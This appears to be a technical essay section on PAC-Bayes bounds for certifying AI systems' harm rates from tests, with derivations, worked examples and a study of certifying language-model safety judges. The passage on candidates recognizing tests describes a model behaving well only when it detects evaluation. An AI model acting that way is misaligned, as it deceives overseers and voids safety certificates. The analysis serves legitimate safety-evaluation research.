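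Consensus sampling protects against a fault in a minority of the models, but not against a fault that all of them share. If every model learned from similar text, they may all be equally poor at predicting how careful people would act in a new situation, and their agreement would be weak evidence that an action is safe.

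## Can safety tests certify every selection within a budget?

Designers who can't be sure their base is safe can test what they select from it. But a system they selected because it passed the tests may have passed by luck, and this becomes more likely as they try more candidates. PAC-Bayes bounds limit how much of a good test record can be due to luck. The limit depends on a KL divergence, so a KL budget can give a guarantee even when nobody knows the base harm rate. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's name for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error.

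In this setting, designers choose among candidates, which may be policies, plans or programs. The base π0 is a distribution over candidates that they fix before testing, and π is the distribution they select after seeing the results. They draw n test situations independently and use the same n for every candidate. Each candidate c has a true harm rate R(c), the probability that it does harm in a new situation from the same source. It also has a measured harm rate r(c), the share of the n tests in which it did harm. Write R_π and r_π for the averages of these rates under π. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the tests, every π satisfies

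kl(r_π‖R_π) ≤ ( KL(π‖π0) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Maurer (2004) proved this form for n ≥ 8 in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. Bisection again gives the largest possible R_π, but the unknown rate is now the second argument of the binary KL.

When the candidates are plans, KL(π‖π0) is the same divergence as in earlier sections. When they are policies, it compares distributions over whole policies and can be far larger than the divergence between the policies' outputs. For example, picking one model out of a million equally likely ones gives a divergence of 13.8 nats, even if all million behave almost identically. An output divergence measured during training therefore can't replace KL(π‖π0) in this formula.

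Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) applied the approach to robots in *PAC-Bayes Control*. Their candidates were control policies and their tests were example environments. They trained the policies to minimize the bound on expected cost in new environments.

### Deriving the bound

Start with one candidate, chosen before the tests, whose true harm rate is R. The number of harms k in n tests follows a binomial distribution. Multiplying the probability of k by e^(n·kl(k/n‖R)) cancels R and leaves the probability of k harms for a candidate whose true rate is exactly k/n. Each such term is at most 1, so the sum over all k is at most n + 1. Maurer's more careful calculation gives

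E_tests[ e^(n·kl(r(c)‖R(c))) ] ≤ 2√n

This bound holds for every candidate, so it also holds on average over the base. Because the designers fixed the base before the tests, we can swap the order of the two averages. The base average E_π0[e^(n·kl(r(c)‖R(c)))] therefore has a mean of at most 2√n over possible sets of tests. By Markov's inequality, this base average is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

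The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then carries the result from the base to the selected distribution. Using n·kl(r(c)‖R(c)) in place of harm severity, and s = 1, it gives

E_π[ n·kl(r(c)‖R(c)) ] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + ln(2√n/δ)

for every π. The binary KL is jointly convex, so kl(r_π‖R_π) is at most the average of kl(r(c)‖R(c)) under π. Dividing by n completes the proof.

The only probabilistic step in the proof is Markov's inequality, which doesn't involve π. So with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of tests, the bound holds for all selected distributions at once. Designers can look at the results and select again as often as they like without new tests.

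### Two worked cases

Suppose the budget is 10 nats, δ is 0.01 and the selected candidates did no harm in 10,000 tests. With a measured rate of zero, the binary KL is −ln(1 − R_π), and ln(2√n/δ) is 9.9, so

R_π ≤ 1 − e^(−19.9/10,000) ≈ 0.2%

Without tests, the binary KL bound would guarantee nothing at the same budget of 10 nats if the base harm rate were known to be 0.1%, because 6.9 nats would be enough to make harm certain. The table compares the guarantees with and without tests at other budgets.

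| Budget (nats) | 10,000 clean tests | 1 million clean tests | No tests, base harm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.0013% | 22.1% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.0022% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.011% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 9.6% | 0.10% | 100% |

About half of the 0.2% is unavoidable. Suppose the base contains very many candidates, each of which does harm in its own random 0.1% of situations. About one candidate in 22,000 passes all 10,000 tests by luck, and conditioning on passing uses 10 nats of KL divergence. The candidates that pass still have a true harm rate of 0.1%. In general, a selection within a budget of B nats can pass all n tests and still have a harm rate of about B/n.

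In the second case, with the same budget and δ, a target of one in a million requires about 24 million clean tests. The budget accounts for 10 million of these, the 99% confidence for 4.6 million, and the term ln(2√n) for 9.2 million. Each extra nat in the budget adds about a million tests.

Any observed harm makes certification slower. If the selected candidates did harm in 1% of 10,000 tests, the true rate could be as high as 1.76%. A hundred times as many tests would reduce the possible excess elevenfold, from 0.76 to 0.07 percentage points, whereas the bound improves ninetyfold when no harm is observed. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) describes the same difference in general terms. With n tests, the uncertainty usually shrinks like 1/√n, but it shrinks like 1/n when the measured rate is zero.

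### How the logic differs from the earlier bounds

In the earlier bounds, safety came from the base, and the budget limited how much of that safety selection could destroy. Here safety comes from the tests, so the base can be terrible. If 99.99% of its candidates did harm every time, discarding them would use 9.2 nats of the budget, and the certificate would be just as good as if designers had started from a careful base.

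The guarantee also depends on how large the budget is compared with n, rather than with ln(1/p). To guarantee a harm rate of at most 0.2% at 10 nats from the base harm rate alone, the base rate would have to be about 10^−2175, which is much harder to achieve than running ten thousand tests.

A test certificate covers only what the tests measure, so designers who rely on one give up a KL budget's coverage of harms that nobody has thought of.

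### Versions that change the answer

Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, trace the approach to work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and by McAllester in the late 1990s. An early McAllester bound, in the form Alquier gives, yields 4.8% instead of 0.2% in the first worked case, because it limits the plain difference between the true and measured rates. Seeger and Langford bounded the binary KL instead, which is much more sensitive when the rates are near zero. Maurer then roughly halved the logarithmic term, from ln(2n) to ln(2√n).

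Catoni's version, from *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), has no √n term, but designers must choose a parameter λ before seeing the results. With λ = 5n, the bound in the first case improves from 0.20% to 0.15%, and a bound of one in a million takes about 15 million tests. Designers would choose this λ if they expected the tests to find no harm. If the measured rate turned out to be 1%, it would give a bound of 5.0%, compared with 1.76% from Maurer's version.

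Designers who select a single candidate can avoid this trade-off. An older result called the Occam's razor bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate c satisfies

kl(r(c)‖R(c)) ≤ ( ln(1/π0(c)) + ln(1/δ) ) / n

The proof allows each candidate a failure probability of δπ0(c), and these sum to δ. When π selects a single candidate c, KL(π‖π0) is ln(1/π0(c)), so the Occam bound is Maurer's bound without the ln(2√n) term. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025) derives Rényi and chi-squared versions that also cover every candidate. These versions use the smallest base probability of any candidate, so they are never tighter than the Occam bound, though the Rényi version approaches it when the base is uniform. Changing the divergence therefore doesn't tighten the bound here, although it helped a lot with rare events.

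Designers can avoid any penalty for selection by choosing one candidate first and then testing it on situations that played no part in the choice. The previous section's limit for a sample with no failures then applies. At 99% confidence, 10,000 tests without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 0.046%, and certifying one in a million takes 4.6 million such tests. For neural networks, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) reports that the best PAC-Bayes bounds are still significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. PAC-Bayes is useful mainly when tests are so scarce that designers want to use them for both selection and certification, or when designers expect to keep selecting afterwards.

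### Certifying language-model judges

Lamb, Torr and Rudner give an example with real models in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026). Their candidates are language models that judge whether another model's replies are safe, and the "harm" is a wrong verdict. They start from a frozen judge and train a small set of extra weights called an adaptor. The base assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−b) to an adaptor that takes b bits to write down, so choosing that adaptor uses about 0.69b nats of the KL budget.

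How much a certificate guarantees then depends on how few bits can describe the change. On BeaverTails, a data set with 300,567 training examples, standard adaptors took 0.8 million to 28 million bits. Even the smallest of these figures, converted to nats, exceeds the number of examples, and the certificates guaranteed nothing. Lamb and colleagues' most compressed adaptor for an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits, or about 63 nats including the code for its length.

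For a smaller judge with 1 billion parameters, the certified error rate on BeaverTails was 22.6%, and the error rate on separate test data was 21.3%. On Egida, a set of jailbreak attempts with only 792 training examples, the rates were 39.4% and 20.4%. The same examples were used for both training and certification. Holding out about 10% of them for testing gave tighter bounds on the two smallest data sets, so certifying on the training examples had only a modest advantage over ordinary testing. On BeaverTails, the certified rate could hardly have been lower, mainly because the judge was wrong about a fifth of the time.

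### What has to be true of the tests

The base must not depend on the tests. Otherwise designers could put all of π0 on a program that has memorized the correct behaviour for the n test situations and does harm everywhere else. Its measured rate and its divergence from the base would both be zero, so the formula would certify it. Lamb and colleagues point out that the base may reflect general knowledge of the kind of situation, but not the particular test sample. Designers can also split their data, as Seeger did, and use one part to build the base and the other to compute the bound.

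The tests also have to be independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and candidates behave the same way on every rewording, then n is 100 and the first worked case gives 16% instead of 0.2%. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) covers sequences in which each observation depends on the one before. Its bound in effect multiplies n by a factor that is smaller when earlier observations affect later ones for longer.

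**Deployment must resemble the tests.** Lamb and colleagues' certificates hold only while the supervised model, its settings, its instructions and the mix of prompts stay the same. Any change requires a new calculation. As with the rare events discussed earlier, even a small shift can multiply the harm rate. If the true harm rate in test-like situations is 0.2%, and the distribution of situations in deployment is 0.1 nats from the one in testing, the binary KL bound allows a harm rate of up to 4.6%. An attacker who chooses the situations can push the rate higher.

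**The tests must detect the harm.** If they catch only one harmful act in ten, a certificate of 0.2% allows a true rate of 2%. If they catch none, as with a harm that appears months later, the certificate puts no limit on its rate. For catastrophes, the tests must be simulations, since nobody can run 24 million trials in which a failure would be a real disaster. The certificate then applies to the simulator, and someone has to argue separately that the real world behaves the same way.

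**Candidates must not recognize the tests.** Suppose a candidate can tell 99 tests in 100 from real use and behaves well in those. Its harm rate in testing is then a hundredth of its rate in deployment, so a certified rate of 0.2% is compatible with 20% in deployment. A candidate that recognizes every test can pass them all, however large n is, and still do harm in deployment. The budget gives little protection, because "behave well if this looks like a test" is a short instruction. If the base gives shorter programs higher probability and the instruction takes 20 bits, including it adds only about 14 nats to the KL divergence. This is an especially bad kind of difference between testing and deployment, because drawing more tests from the same source doesn't reduce it.

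Even when all of this holds, the bound covers the average over π, not each candidate. With an average of 0.2%, 1% of the candidates drawn from π could still do harm 10% of the time. The average is the relevant rate if the system draws a new candidate for every use, but designers who draw one candidate and deploy it permanently would have a 1% chance of deploying one of these harmful candidates. Alquier gives a bound for a single draw, in which the log-ratio of the drawn candidate replaces the KL divergence. Hellström and colleagues note that such bounds apply to one selection rule rather than to every π at once.

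A certificate with δ = 0.01 has up to a 1% chance of being wrong because the tests happened to be unrepresentative. That is ten thousand times the harm rate in the one-in-a-million case. Reducing δ to one in a million takes relatively few extra tests, though, raising the number of clean tests needed from about 24 million to 33 million.
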